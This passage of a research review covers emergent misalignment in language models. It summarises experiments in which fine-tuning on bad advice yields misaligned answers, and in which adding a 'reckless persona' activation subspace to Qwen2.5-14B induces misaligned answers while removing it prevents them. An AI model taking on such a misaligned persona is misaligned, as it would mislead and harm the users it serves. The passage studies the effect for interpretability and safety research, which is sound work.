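In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (July 2026), Nadaf, an independent researcher, tested the same idea without an SAE. Before any misalignment training, Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same reply twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the reply was identical, the difference in activations reflected how the model represented the speaker.

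Nadaf reduced the differences for each of four subjects to the four main directions, which span a small subspace. Two such subspaces, with perpendicular unit directions $\mathbf{u}_i$ and $\mathbf{v}_j$, can be compared by

$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4}(\mathbf{u}_i\cdot\mathbf{v}_j)^2$$

which is 1 if they coincide and averages $4/5120$, or about 0.0008, for random subspaces in this model. The average for the four subjects was 0.51. The shared part overlapped only slightly (0.18) with one built in the same way from differences in writing style.

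Removing this subspace from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the subspace to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers, while adding a random vector of the same length produced none. Nadaf chose the subspace before looking at any model organism, so it could not have been fitted to the results.

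Nadaf also compared three published model organisms, trained on medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. Fine-tuning had shifted their activations in nearly the same direction, with a similarity score of 0.90. Chance alone would give about 0.014, but the same calculation on models with random changes gave 0.11, because the processing creates some resemblance. Nadaf therefore used 0.11 as the baseline. Researchers comparing dictionaries should similarly use random dictionaries as a baseline.

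A serious weakness of the removal experiment is that it also eliminated the narrow bad advice the model was trained to give, so the subspace may be needed to portray any bad character and not specifically for misalignment. The random subspace was the same size but probably carried much less of the model's activity, and Nadaf didn't run a control matched for activity. Removing the subspace after training reduced misalignment by only 36%, so a trained model may have other ways to express it. The results come from one model, and Nadaf's fine-tunes on insecure code produced no more misalignment than the harmless educational version.

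Drake and Eberstadt (2026) partially replicate this result in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. According to Nadaf, their version of the removal also reduced misalignment in two other sizes of Qwen. But when they steered away from the direction during training, misalignment in a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 24% to 51%, with only one seed per condition. Whether an intervention based on this direction works may therefore depend on its details.

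*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes that, rather than a persona taking over, the model partly loses its ability to keep characters distinct and consistent, and tests this with role-play questionnaires. A rise in latent #10 could then be one symptom of wider damage. Damage alone does not easily explain the injection results, because an undamaged model became misaligned as soon as the researchers added one latent or subspace. Both processes could still occur in a fine-tuned model.

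### Where the two kinds of evidence meet

The dictionary results and Nadaf's results have different weaknesses. Latent #10 could depend on the seed or size of one SAE, which don't affect Nadaf's method. But Nadaf had to decide in advance to look for reckless speakers, whereas Wang and colleagues found a villain through their ranking without looking for one. Nadaf also studied only a chat model, so those results can't show whether pre-training created the subspace. Wang and colleagues' SAE came from the base model, so its latent reflects something present before chat training, at least in GPT-4o.

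Their agreement makes it considerably more likely that narrow training on bad examples strengthens a representation of bad characters that the model already had. It is weaker evidence that latent #10, or any other single latent, is that representation. The two lines of work also share the weakness of relying mainly on synthetic bad advice and on language models that judge answers to similar questions. If synthetic advice has a peculiar effect, it would appear in both.

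A more direct check would use one model that has both a dictionary and a persona subspace. For a latent with decoder vector $\mathbf{d}$, the share of its squared length inside the subspace is

$$\frac{\|P\mathbf{d}\|^2}{\|\mathbf{d}\|^2}$$

where $P$ projects a vector onto the subspace. For a random vector and a four-dimensional subspace of Qwen2.5-14B's activations, the average is 0.08%. If an organism's steering latents had shares of 30% or 40%, they would be parts of the same structure. The researcher could then retrain the SAE with new seeds. Even if the individual latents didn't return, their replacements might lie in the same subspace, and a comparison between organisms could rely on that subspace instead of any one latent.
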